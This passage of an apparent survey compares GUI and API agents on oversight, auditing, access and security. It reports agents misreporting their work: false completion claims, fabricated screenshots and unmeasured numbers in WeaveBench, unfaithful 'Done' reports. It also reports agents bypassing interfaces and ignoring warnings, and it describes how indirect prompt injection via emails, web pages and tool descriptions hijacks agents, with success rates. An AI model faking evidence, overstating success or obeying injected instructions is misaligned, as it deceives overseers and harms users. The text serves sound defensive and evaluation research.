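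The researchers then built the checklist into the full log and tested it with 12 new people. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the checklist and 35 of 48 with the ordinary log. When they recognized a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds with the checklist and 271 without it. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the checklist and 3.6 without it. The rows of green check marks may have raised their confidence, since the checklist marked a requirement as met whenever the agent's log did, even if the log was wrong.

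API and CLI agents can have equivalent displays. *AgentClick* (2026) adds a review screen to agents that run in a terminal. The user can edit a plan, rewrite part of an email draft and explain the change, or use another device to approve a request. For an email, this is arguably better than a live screen, because the user reads the finished message instead of watching the agent type it.

### When should the agent stop and ask?

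With a takeover button, users must still decide when to check on the agent. In a pilot study by Zhou and colleagues, six of eight people said they were unsure when to check, even though they could take control. Seven disliked checking only at the end. When they found an error at the end, they typically retraced the run from the beginning to find the mistake, corrected it and had the agent redo the rest.

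Checking after every step would waste most of the time that the agent saves. The best interval is easy to work out in a simplified case. Suppose that each step takes *s* seconds and goes wrong with a small probability *e*, and that a check takes the user *c* seconds. If the user checks every *k* steps, the checks add *c*/*k* seconds per step. A mistake happens on average halfway between two checks, so the agent has to redo about *k*/2 steps, which adds *esk*/2 seconds per step. The total is lowest at:

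*k* = √(2*c* / (*es*))

With a 20-second check, 5-second steps and a 2% error rate, the user should check every 20 steps. If the error rate falls to 0.5%, the best interval doubles to 40 steps.

Zhou and colleagues' own model also includes the time people take to find and correct the mistake. They used it to schedule checks for 48 people supervising agents. Tasks took 13.54% less time than when people checked only at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred the scheduled checks.

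A schedule like this makes sense only for mistakes that the user will notice and the agent can reverse. The user needs to check a payment before the agent makes it, however recently they last looked at its work. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends asking for confirmation when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the task's ordinary scope.

A rule that certain actions need the user's approval is easiest to enforce on named functions, because the harness can hold every call to `send_payment` until the user approves it. A click is harder to classify. The action `left_click` at (512, 742) looks the same whether the button there is Save or Pay, so the harness has to identify the control or rely on the model to recognize it. Shell commands can be just as hard to classify, since a script may delete files partway through.

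The other approach is to let the model decide when to ask. Besides clicks and commands, Qwen-UI-Agent has an `ask_user` action, which it uses to request missing information or get confirmation before it handles sensitive data or a payment. In one example, a flight cancellation notice arrives on the user's phone. The agent searches for other flights through an API, asks the user to approve one, and then rebooks through the phone's screen. The user can also take over to log in or pay. Microsoft's computer-using agents similarly send their questions to a person chosen in the settings.

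This works only if the model asks when it should. In Tang and colleagues' study, Operator asked participants to confirm orders, and they almost always examined the order before agreeing. But it chose among similar products without consulting them, which frustrated those who wanted to choose for themselves. Asking about everything doesn't work well either, because people who have to approve many requests stop reading them, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". Tang and colleagues' participants each oversaw only eight short tasks, probably too few for such fatigue to set in.

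Guo and colleagues trained models to predict when a particular kind of user would want to intervene. When they built these predictions into a web agent, users rated it 36.8% more useful.

### A separate desktop for the agent

A GUI agent that uses the computer's real mouse and keyboard locks the user out while it works, sometimes for minutes at a time. UFO2 (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a Windows agent that combines screen actions with API calls, avoids this by working in a picture-in-picture desktop, a second desktop nested inside the user's own. Windows' remote desktop technology gives the agent a separate session there, so the user can keep typing in one document while the agent clicks through another.

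The user can look at UFO2's nested desktop at any time, so the agent is easier to supervise than one on a distant server. But it is also easier to ignore than an agent that has taken over the mouse, since the nested desktop is mainly meant to let the user get on with other work. When UFO2 changes a document through an API call, a user who is watching may see the text change without seeing a click.

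## Which is easier to debug and audit?

If a user discovers a week later that an agent booked a meeting on the wrong day, they have to work from the records saved during the run. Debugging the agent means finding the cause of the error, and auditing it means establishing what it did. A live view helps with these tasks only if somebody saved it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) treats a sequence of actions, not a single action, as the unit of harm, so the record has to keep the actions in order, along with what the agent read and which approvals it received.

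### Screenshots and call logs

A GUI agent's record consists mostly of screenshots and input events, such as a click at (612, 430), while an API agent's record contains function names, arguments, return values and error codes. The service that receives the API calls usually keeps its own log, which the agent can't normally edit. Clicks in a web application also reach a server, but the server's log may show them as ordinary requests from the user's browser.

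Call logs are much easier to search than screenshots. To find every meeting that an API agent booked for March 9, a company can search the logged calls for that date. With a GUI agent, a person or a model has to read the screenshots. But a screenshot can show things that no function returns, such as a warning banner that the agent ignored.

The record also has to include exactly what the model received, because this can differ from what was on the screen. In *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026), 88 of 335 failures came from screenshots, element lists or other screen evidence that didn't match the live interface. Even a perfect screen recording would not explain the agent's actions in those cases.

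### The same wrong date in both records

Suppose the user asked for a meeting at 4:00 PM on March 8, and the calendar shows it at 4:00 PM on March 9. The API agent's log might contain this call:

`create_event(title="LLM Agent", start="2025-03-09T16:00", minutes=60)`

The wrong date is in the call, so the error happened there or earlier. If a previous tool result also contained March 9, the agent probably copied it. If the call had contained the right date, the fault would be in the wrapper or the calendar service. The investigator can narrow the cause by comparing the date the user requested, the date the agent sent and the date the service stored.

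Exact values can still mislead. When it is 4:00 PM on March 8 in Los Angeles, it is midnight on March 9 in UTC, the standard reference time. A service that replies in UTC would return March 9 for a correct booking at that time. An auditor who overlooked the time zone would mistake the booking for an error, and an agent that overlooked it might "correct" the meeting to the wrong day.

The GUI agent's input log contains no date, so the investigator has to find the screenshot taken before the click and see that (612, 430) falls in the square for March 9. The next screenshot shows a form with March 9 filled in, which confirms that the click introduced the error. The agent's written reasoning may show whether it chose the wrong day or aimed at the right square and missed. If the click was part of a batch and the harness saved only the last screenshot, the record shows the wrong date but not which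 action caused it.

| | GUI agent's record | API agent's record |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the wrong value? | In a screenshot | In the text of a call or reply |
| When did the error enter? | Between two screenshots, if the harness saved both | At the first message with the wrong date |
| What caused it? | Click position and written reasoning give clues | Earlier results and written reasoning give clues |
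| What does a replay need? | The same starting state and screen layout | The same data, permissions and API version |

A replay repeats the recorded actions without running the model, whereas rerunning the agent may produce different actions. Replaying `create_event` on the live calendar would create a second meeting, so the investigator needs a test copy. Replaying the click is more fragile because a calendar that opens on the current month will show different dates at the same position in April.

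*EchoPath* (2026), a system that lets GUI agents reuse recorded steps, has a model compare screenshots from before and after each step. The model is instructed not to infer success from signs such as an application running. It can also use evidence from outside the screen, such as a new file in the downloads folder.

### How much do better records help?

*CUADebug* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI models could find the cause of a failed GUI run. People first traced each of 204 failed OSWorld runs to the earliest step that introduced the decisive error. Two annotators, working separately, chose the same step in 85.8% of the runs.

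The study then compared two ways of giving a debugging model the evidence. The simpler method supplied the whole run as text with the last few screenshots, and the model answered at once. The other let the model choose which steps to inspect, and showed it the action, the agent's reasoning, and the before and after screenshots for each of those steps. On 144 runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the debugger, the second method raised the share of runs in which the debugger identified the exact step from 20.8% to 29.2%. The share in which it identified both the step and the type of error rose from 11.1% to 19.4%.

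The debugger still chose the wrong step in about 70% of the runs, although the models tested are now old. Its diagnoses were useful anyway. When the agent retried the 144 failed tasks from a point just before the error, which people had identified, it completed 20 with only its history and 43 with a diagnosis and notes from earlier failures. When the model supplied both the restart point and the diagnosis, without notes from earlier failures, the agent completed 41.

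The two debugging methods differ in several ways, so these gains don't come from paired screenshots alone. The results were mixed on smaller sets of runs by other agents. The study also included no API agents, so it doesn't show how much easier it is to debug from a call log.

### When a click changes nothing

A silent failure produces no error. For a GUI agent, the simplest case is a click that lands on its target but has no effect. In one run on the business software ServiceNow, an agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results".

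An unchanged screen doesn't prove that a click failed, though. *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) gives the example of choosing a color in a drawing program, which may not change the screen until the agent draws a line. A changed screen doesn't prove success either, since a calendar form can show the right date and time before the event has been saved. For this reason, some tasks in the benchmark *ComponentBench* (2026) count as complete only after the agent has clicked a control such as Apply, Save or OK.

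*Screenshots Are Not State* (2026) puts the limit formally. Let *Y* be whether the task succeeded, *S* the final screen, and *R* the result of a further inspection, such as reopening the saved event or querying the calendar's database. A checker that sometimes approves runs can't rule out silent errors from one screenshot alone. It needs an inspection for which

*I*(*Y*; *R* | *S*) > 0

*R* therefore has to contain information about success that the screenshot lacks. If a saved and an unsaved event look identical on the screen, reading the screenshot more accurately won't distinguish them.

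When a recording never shows the state that decides a run's outcome, a checker can often still find that state through the GUI, as was possible in 33 OSWorld runs that *VeriCUA* (2026) examines. Recordings of long runs are especially weak evidence when a checker sees only the end. When AI judges assessed OSWorld runs in *OSReward* (2026), their accuracy fell from 76% to 57% on runs of more than 16 steps, because the last five screenshots could not confirm the earlier work. False passes made up 88% of all their errors.

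A checker sometimes rejects correct work, and if it checks every action, these mistakes add up over a run just as the agent's own errors do. A checker with an independent 1% chance of rejecting each correct step would stop 63% of correct 100-step runs. If only three of those steps save or send anything, checking only those lowers the figure to 3%.

### When a call reports success

An API can return HTTP 200, the standard web code for success, after ignoring part of a request. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a clear case in a commercial people-search service. A search for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees returned 28,417 people when the agent used the exact terms the service expected. Writing `vice_president` instead of `vp` returned zero. Writing the range with a hyphen instead of a comma returned 160,884, the same number as leaving the range out, and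 none of the replies contained an error message.

The researchers sent 219 altered calls to services from 27 companies. When the schema defined the permitted values in a form that software could check, all 111 bad calls produced an error. When only the written description gave the rule, 44 of 61 bad calls failed without an error. All the calls passed through one company's gateway, which checked them against the schema first, and several of the researchers work for that company. Still, the advice to define permitted values in the schema seems sound. For one set of parameters, models chose a wrong value in all 88 attempts when the description gave only examples, and in none of 89 when the schema listed every permitted value.

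Agents noticed 12% of these failures on their own and repaired none. In 41% of cases, the agent told the user that something did not exist when it did.

Extra queries can expose some silent failures. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, used a rule that any correct filter must obey. Suppose a calendar has 40 meetings in March. The number with Anya plus the number without her must be 40. If the server ignores the filter, both queries return 40, for a total of 80.

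Dip and colleagues built a test with deliberately faulty APIs and gave it to seven open models. Without a check, 74.0% of the answers were wrong. Warning the model that a result had failed the check lowered this only to 70.1%, because the models usually reported the number anyway. When the harness withheld the number, only 1.7% of answers were wrong. For three newer GPT-5.6 models, the share of wrong answers fell from 70.2% to 0.5%. In most of these cases, the agent said it couldn't determine the answer, so the check prevented wrong answers but didn't find the right ones.

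After an action such as creating a meeting, an agent can check the result by reading the event back and comparing it with the request. Dip and colleagues list this check but did not test it. It can raise false alarms. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes systems in which a change takes time to appear, so the first read may return the old calendar. An action can also partly succeed, for example by creating the event without sending the invitations.

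The call log may not show which component failed. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) argues that a silent failure is a property of the whole chain of agent, wrapper, API and tool. For example, if the wrapper drops a filter that the agent sent correctly, tracing the fault to the wrapper requires logs from both the agent and the service.

### The agent's own account

An agent's closing message is a poor substitute for either record. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' closing messages with the database in AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps. Coding agents that explicitly declared completion claimed success in 75.8% of their failures.

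An agent's claim about its work can be wrong even when it ran real checks. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests and reported "Done" after uploading its changes to a different place from the one the requested code review was tracking.

*StateAct* (2026) therefore gives its final checker only the user's instruction and access to the computer, without the agent's plan or explanation. The checker must look for the result in the saved file or application data. For a calendar task, it would read the stored events. Such a checker can find a wrong date, but it needs the run's history to determine how the date got there or whether the agent faked its evidence.

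### What WeaveBench's judge found

*WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, June 2026) provides some of the best evidence on faked results. It is a benchmark of 114 long tasks that need both the screen and programmatic tools. Many tasks ask for several deliverables, such as a repaired file, a measurement and a screenshot of the result. An agent can produce something that looks like each of these without doing the work.

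The judge is itself an AI agent, running GPT-5.5, with tools for opening files, viewing images and running commands. It also has the complete trajectory. It scores a run as follows:

1. It divides the requirements for each deliverable into three to eight clauses. For a screenshot, these could be that it shows the real application, that a list has at least 100 entries, and that a certain label is red.
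2. It looks for evidence on each clause and marks it satisfied, partly satisfied or false. A partly satisfied clause counts half. If a required clause isn't satisfied, the deliverable can score at most 0.40.
3. It rates the run from 0 to 1 on eight dimensions, including task completion, authenticity of evidence, tool use and final state.
4. It searches the trajectory for nine kinds of shortcut. It may flag one only if it can quote the evidence and is at least 85% confident.

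The final score is:

*s* = 0 if the judge finds a shortcut, and otherwise min(average of the eight ratings, deliverable score)

A run needs a score of at least 0.8 to pass. If its ratings average 0.9 but its deliverables score 0.7, the run gets 0.7 and fails, so a good process can't make up for a bad result.

GPT-5.5 passed 53.5% of tasks under a judge that saw only the finished deliverables and 33.3% under the full judge, a difference of 23 tasks. Across four GPT models, the full judge lowered pass rates by 10.3 to 20.2 percentage points. Some deliverables used fabricated images, and others contained numbers that the agent had written in without measuring anything. The agents were told not to do this, and could leave out a screenshot they could not capture and explain why.

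Faking may not explain all of the difference, because the full judge also marks down poor procedure. The judge could also make mistakes, and one mistaken flag reduces a run's score to zero. A co-author checked its verdicts against the trajectories, and the quotations let other people check them too.

The trajectories also include an honest mistake. An agent edited a Word document through the command line and then opened it in LibreOffice, which displayed an old copy. The agent concluded that its edit had failed, repeated the procedure and overwrote the correct file with an outdated version. The command log shows the two edits and the screenshot shows the old text, so an investigator needs both records, in chronological order, to see why the agent made the second edit.

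### Correct work marked as failure

Benchmarks can also wrongly mark runs as failures. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 public runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. They judged 23 of these verdicts, or 15.3%, to be wrong. In 16 cases, the agent had done the task but the checker rejected the result. In the other seven, the task was broken. One OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery information.

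Two AI models labeled every run, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of them, including every run the models disagreed on. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is 10.4% to 22.0%. The study covered only recorded failures, so it can't show how many recorded successes were false. Adding 15.3% to an agent's score would be a mistake, because errors of the kind *WeaveBench* found would lower the score.

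The reliability of a benchmark's verdicts may depend on how it checks results. The researchers found no wrong verdicts among 24 runs on WorkArena, which checks the records stored in ServiceNow. On WebArena, five of 23 verdicts were wrong, partly because it compares answers as strings of text. Twenty-four runs are too few to establish that checking stored records makes verdicts reliable. If 10% of WorkArena's failure verdicts were wrong, a sample of 24 would still contain none of them about 8% of the time.

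The most common fault, found in 29.5% of the 122 genuine failures, was repeating an action that had no effect. Dong and colleagues suggest that a simple program could flag many of these failures by checking for repeated actions between identical screenshots. They have not tested such a program, and a slow page could set it off by mistake.

The study also measured what screenshots add to a written record. Without them, one AI judge changed 12 of its verdicts and the other changed 13. The judges also identified fewer correct runs that had been wrongly marked as failures, with one dropping from 14 to eight and the other from 10 to six. Text logs are easier to search, but for GUI runs they leave out evidence that can reverse a verdict.

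### A record for mixed runs

An agent that uses both interfaces needs one record that covers both. Suppose it creates the meeting through the API and then uses the screen to make it green, because the API has no input for color. While doing so, it accidentally drags the event to the next day. A useful record might look like this:

| Time | Interface | Action | Event before | Event after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
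| 10:02:11 | Calendar API | `create_event`, March 8, 4:00 PM | None | March 8, default color |
| 10:02:40 | Screen | Click "Green" | March 8, default color | March 8, green |
| 10:02:52 | Screen | Drag from (540, 430) to (612, 430) | March 8, green | March 9, green |

The API log alone would contain a correct booking, and the input log alone would contain a drag with no date. The error is easy to find if the logs share one clock and include the event's state before and after each action. That state should come from the calendar's stored data where possible, with screenshots alongside it. If reading the data after every action is too slow, the harness can read it only when the agent saves, sends or deletes something.

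The interface column has to describe what the agent operated, which may differ from the name of the tool. When Li, Zhou and colleagues sorted GPT-5.5's calls by tool, 33.9% were GUI actions. The share rose to 62.9% when they also counted screenshots, clicks and keystrokes that the agent had produced through the shell. A log that labeled those "shell command" would hide much of the agent's screen work.

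Recent proposals agree on most of what else a log should contain. *Auditable Agents* (2026) recommends recording each tool call's name, full arguments, output and time, and the decision that allowed it. In its tests, checking calls before they ran and producing records that reveal tampering added less than 10 milliseconds. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) includes a sample log entry that also links the call to the session, the agent's plan and the permission used. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also recommends recording outcomes and reasoning, and giving users a way to inspect what the agent did for them.

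An agent that can edit its own log could remove the evidence of a mistake or an attack. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), the US National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence has called for logs that agents can't tamper with. One method is to store in each entry a code calculated from the previous entry, so that if an old entry is changed, it no longer matches the code in the next. These protections don't keep the log private, and a complete record may contain emails, customer data and details of the agent's access credentials, which would be valuable to an attacker.

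## What access does each need, and how can it be misused?

An agent needs credentials to act in somebody's account. An API agent usually sends an access token, a secret code that specifies whose data the agent may use and for what. (These are unrelated to the tokens that a model reads.) A GUI agent usually works in a browser or application where the user has already logged in. Zhang and colleagues rate GUI agents as riskier because access to a whole interface is harder to restrict than access to single functions.

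### Reading email without sending it

Suppose a user wants an agent to summarize new email every morning but never to send any. With an API, the email service can issue a token that permits only searching and reading. If the agent calls `send_message`, the service rejects the call. Because the service enforces this limit, it holds even if the model misunderstands its instructions or somebody tricks the model.

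A GUI agent working in the user's own mailbox can read, reply to, forward and delete messages, and open the settings page. The user can tell it not to send anything, but the email service will accept a click on Send from the agent just as it would from the user. The harness could try to block sending, but it would have to recognize every button and keyboard shortcut that sends a message.

| Arrangement | What stops the agent from sending email as the user? |
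|---|---|
| API with a read-only token | The email service |
| API with a token for the whole mailbox | Only the model's instructions |
| Tool server with reading tools and a token for the whole mailbox | The tool server, if the agent can't get at the token |
| Browser logged in as the user | Only the model's instructions |
| Browser logged in to a separate account with read-only access | The email service |
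| Shell on a computer that stores the user's email credentials | Only the model's instructions |

As the table shows, whether an agent uses an API or a GUI is a poor guide to how much it can do. A developer in a hurry may request a token for the whole mailbox, and an agent with that token can delete ten thousand messages faster than a GUI agent could select them. Shell access can be even broader, since it may reach files, saved passwords and programs unrelated to email.

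A user can also confine a GUI agent. One way is to give it a separate account, if the service allows mailbox sharing with limited permissions. A sandbox, such as a virtual machine with no personal files, protects the rest of the computer but not accounts the agent has logged in to. The user can require confirmation for the remaining risky actions, which works as long as the user reads the requests.

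Even a read-only agent can do harm. A mailbox contains private messages and often password reset links for other accounts, so an agent that can read it and contact outside websites could leak what it finds.

### Instructions hidden in content

Prompt injection is an attack that places instructions where a model will read and may obey them. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker never talks to the agent. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes instructions hidden in web pages, emails, documents, images, database records and tool descriptions. The attack is possible because a language model receives the user's request and everything it reads during the task as one input, and it has no certain way to tell which parts are instructions.

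A GUI agent can read a malicious email on the screen, and an API agent can read the same email in the result of a function call. *LivePI* (2026) attacks a single agent through emails, group chats, local files, web pages, API responses and code repositories. In one scenario, the agent receives a request in a WhatsApp group to transfer cryptocurrency.

Web pages are especially exposed to malicious instructions because so many people can add content to them. Anthropic says these instructions can appear in places such as embedded documents, advertisements and scripts, and that an attacker who influences a browser agent can do damage in many ways. On phones, *MIRAGE* (2026) tested malicious instructions in content that ordinary users can post. All five GUI agents were vulnerable across 1,111 samples, and success depended more on the attacker's aim and the app than on the model. At least 30% of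 the attacks worked in Amazon, X, Facebook and Temu, where posts or listings fill much of the screen. Attacks were less successful in apps with mostly chat bubbles, short captions or media playback, such as WhatsApp and Spotify.

Tool descriptions are an additional weak point for API agents because a malicious instruction there can look like part of the normal procedure. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) updated tools with descriptions that instructed the agent to make extra calls, and Claude Code made them in 297 of 300 tasks. The harness can evidently matter as much as the model, since OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, made no extra calls in 300 tasks with the same model and the same instructions in its saved tool descriptions.

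The study also describes an attack that needs no hidden instructions. A tool is harmless when someone reviews it, but a later update adds an unauthorized operation to its code. The agent makes its usual call and gets its usual answer, so nothing suspicious appears in the model's input. To guard against this, someone has to review the update or limit what the tool itself may access.

Instructions can also arrive in tool results. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) added an instruction to one of the first five results that an agent received, with 20 trials for each position. The attack worked in 60% of trials when the instruction was in the first result, 20% in the second, 10% in the third, and none in the fourth or fifth. But the model was GPT-4o-mini, which is old and small, and with 20 trials the true rate for the fourth and fifth positions could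 still be as high as 16%.

A narrow token limits what these injections can do if they succeed, but it doesn't prevent them. The email agent with a read-only token might try to follow an instruction to forward the user's messages, but it couldn't send them. The token doesn't prevent misuse of the operations it allows. As *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) points out, an injected instruction can steer an agent without breaking any access rule.

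### How often do attacks succeed?

Published attack success rates range from zero to nearly 100%, depending on the model, the safeguards and how many tries the attacker gets. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports rates near 100% across models and kinds of deployment in a public competition. In a later competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models in 41 scenarios covering tool calling, coding and computer use. Of those attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Rates by model ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

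A low rate per attempt may not protect anyone for long, because sending another email costs an attacker almost nothing. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*

At *p* = 0.5%, 200 attempts would succeed at least once 63% of the time.

Real attack attempts aren't independent of each other. In a February 2026 computer-use test of Claude Opus 4.6 without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's system card, the document that describes a model's safety tests. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have passed 78.6% after only eight. Some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others, and about a fifth withstood all 200 attempts. With safeguards on, at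 least one of 200 attempts still succeeded 57.1% of the time.

Newer models do far better. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives these success rates for attackers:

| Model | Computer use, one attempt | Browser use, no safeguards | Browser use, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 80.4% | 7.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 55.4% | 4.1% |
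| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

The computer-use and browser columns come from separate tests, so comparing them doesn't show that browsers are more dangerous than desktops. The effect of the browser safeguards is clearer, since they cut the rate for Opus 4.6 by more than 90%.

Progress since then has been uneven. Before safeguards, attackers hijacked Claude Opus 4.8's browser agent about 31% of the time, a much worse result than Mythos Preview's, according to VentureBeat's report on the May 2026 system card for Opus 4.8. The rate for Opus 4.8's successor, Claude Opus 5, was zero across 129 browser scenarios, as reported in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

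A score of zero covers only the attacks tested, and attackers adapt, so Gray Swan keeps repeating its public competition. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026, with scenarios in coding, computer use and tool use.

### Is the screen easier to attack?

The same Opus 4.6 system card has the closest thing to a direct comparison. None of 200 attempts succeeded in a constrained coding environment, compared with the 78.6% in computer use. Anthropic tested coding, computer use and browser use separately, each against attackers who adapt, so the tasks, the content the agent reads and the harmful goals can all differ along with the interface. VentureBeat nevertheless presents the results as the same attack moved to a different interface. A coding agent also works through files and commands, so its result is weak evidence about an API agent that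 reads strangers' emails.

In spring 2026, a VentureBeat review found that Anthropic had published prompt injection results for four surfaces (tool use, coding, computer use and browsers) and OpenAI for one (connectors to other services). It found none in Google's documents on Gemini 3.

Research benchmarks leave the same gap. *INFUSE* (2026) records how each instruction reached the agent, but its agents work only in a terminal. *VPI-Bench* (2025) compares agents confined to a browser with agents that can also use local files and a shell, but both kinds of agent read the attack on a screen. *Breaking the Protocol* (January 2026) reported that no earlier work had measured whether MCP makes attacks succeed more often than an equivalent connection without it.

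There is no good evidence that either interface is inherently easier to attack, because none of these studies compared them fairly. A fair test would put the same malicious email in two copies of a mailbox and have the same model read one through an API and the other on the screen, with equal power to act afterwards. Narrow API permissions are useful either way, because they limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

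*VPI-Bench* also shows why success rates can mislead. It reports an attempt to include the GUI agent UI-TARS, which fell for the attacks but wasn't capable enough to carry out the malicious tasks. A weak agent can therefore look safe, and a more capable version could be more dangerous even if it fell for no more attacks.

### Harm without an attacker

An agent can misuse its access while doing exactly what the user asked. For some tasks, *OSWorld 2.0* checks whether the agent caused harmful side effects, separately from whether it finished the job.

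In one case, an agent had to push a code repository to GitLab, a site for storing and sharing code. One of the files contained an API key, which the agent uploaded along with everything else. In another, an agent mixing audio noticed that the computer had only about 398 MB of free disk space and downloaded 372 MB of audio files anyway. According to the benchmark's report, this used up the remaining storage and risked crashing the system.

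A scan for secrets before each upload could have caught the leaked key, and a storage limit could have stopped the download. Narrow permissions would not have prevented the leak, because the agent needed permission to push the repository, and such permissions control which operations are allowed, not what data they contain. Neither problem depends much on the interface, since a person can also upload a key or fill a disk through a GUI.

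The researchers also checked 216 runs, 108 each by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, for agents that forced their way past obstacles. In about 14% of the runs, the agent extracted hidden application data, for example by using browser functions to read a page's internal state. In about 33%, it bypassed the visible interface. One agent repeatedly shut down LibreOffice and ignored its warnings about recovering documents.

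Some of these shortcuts may have been harmless, because a programmatic route is often sensible. But an agent that writes directly to the stored data skips the GUI's warnings and checks.

### Does the service have to agree?

The user's permission may not be enough, because the service may not want the agent there. With an API, the service decides who gets a key, limits how often each key holder can call the API, and revokes the key of anyone who breaks its rules. A GUI agent uses the user's login and can look like an ordinary visitor. Services try to keep such agents out with terms of use and with bot detection, which looks for signs that software is controlling the browser. One possible sign is the user-agent string, a short text that a browser sends to identify itself to a website.

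Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity is the main American test of these limits so far. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser whose AI assistant can shop on Amazon for the user. Before the launch, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Amazon could have blocked the assistant if Perplexity had identified it in the user-agent string, and Perplexity's decision not to do so was at the core of the dispute. According to PPC Land's account of the complaint, Amazon set up a technical barrier in August 2025, and Perplexity released a version that got around it within 24 hours. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly changed the string to avoid a block.

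Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. A federal appeals court paused the order, then threw it out on August 4, 2026.

In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Smith (2026) explains that Comet runs on the user's computer. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, but only the browser communicates with Amazon. The hacking law applies to whoever "accesses" a computer, and given this design, the court concluded that the user accessed Amazon's computers, with the assistant as a tool. The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminals.

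Amazon had also argued that the assistant created security risks. The court found the evidence weak, because only one of the expert's examples involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon.

The court ruled narrowly, leaving open whether a company that controlled its agent differently would itself be accessing the site, and whether Perplexity could be liable under other kinds of law. Many agents run in a remote desktop, where the agent company's own machine may load the page, so the court's reasoning might not protect them. The judges also wrote that Amazon can regulate access through its terms of service. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes a retailer that can set rules for its site but can't use these two laws against agents running on a shopper's own machine.

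Amazon asked the court to reconsider and argued, according to MLex (2026), that website owners should set the terms on which AI agents enter their systems. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on September 10.

Amazon then turned to contract law. On September 21, it filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The lawsuit was still going on, and no court had decided whether to bar Perplexity permanently.

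Amazon had also just blocked Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Muse's users saw a message saying that access by an unauthorized agent violated the Conditions of Use they had agreed to. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods and can use details in secure storage without seeing them.

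A GUI agent can lose access suddenly. Even if it can operate every button in an online store, the store may detect and block it. An API agent can lose access too, but the terms of access are usually clearer from the start.

### What happens when an agent has both?

A hybrid agent can receive malicious instructions through either the screen or the programmatic interface, and act on them through either one. This allows two kinds of attack that are not possible against an agent with only one interface, because the instructions arrive through one interface and the agent acts through the other. For example, a web page on the screen could lead the agent to run a shell command, or a tool result could lead it to click a button in the user's bank account.

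Qwen-UI-Agent has even more combinations. According to the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*, it can receive a screenshot, command results and API responses together at each step, and it can act through all three channels. A safeguard that checks only web pages will miss an instruction in a tool result. The extra combinations don't necessarily make the agent several times as likely to be hijacked, since the routes differ in how exposed they are and the same model reads all of them.

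The second interface can also let the agent get around limits on the first. If the email agent has a read-only token and a browser logged in to the same mailbox, it can't call `send_message`, but it can open the mailbox and click Send. To keep the agent from sending email, the user has to remove that login, give the browser a restricted account, or block sending some other way across both interfaces. A shell that can access the browser's saved login needs the same restrictions.

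## How do hybrid agents combine the two interfaces?

A developer can decide in advance whether a hybrid agent uses the screen or a programmatic interface at each point in a task, or a model can decide while the agent works. Hybrid designs differ mainly in who or what makes this decision and in how much information about what happened through one interface is available when the agent uses the other.

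### Three patterns

In *API Agents vs. GUI Agents*, Zhang and colleagues describe three ways of combining the interfaces.

A vendor can wrap a GUI workflow in a function, as with the `GenerateReport` function, which wraps the accounting program's menus. The agent is then an ordinary API agent, although the function still depends on the old screens.

An orchestrator, a component that coordinates the work, can instead choose an interface for each step. In the bank's loan process, it calls an API for the credit check and uses a GUI agent to update the customer record. This hides the choice from the user, but the orchestrator needs complicated logic to choose well while the task is running.

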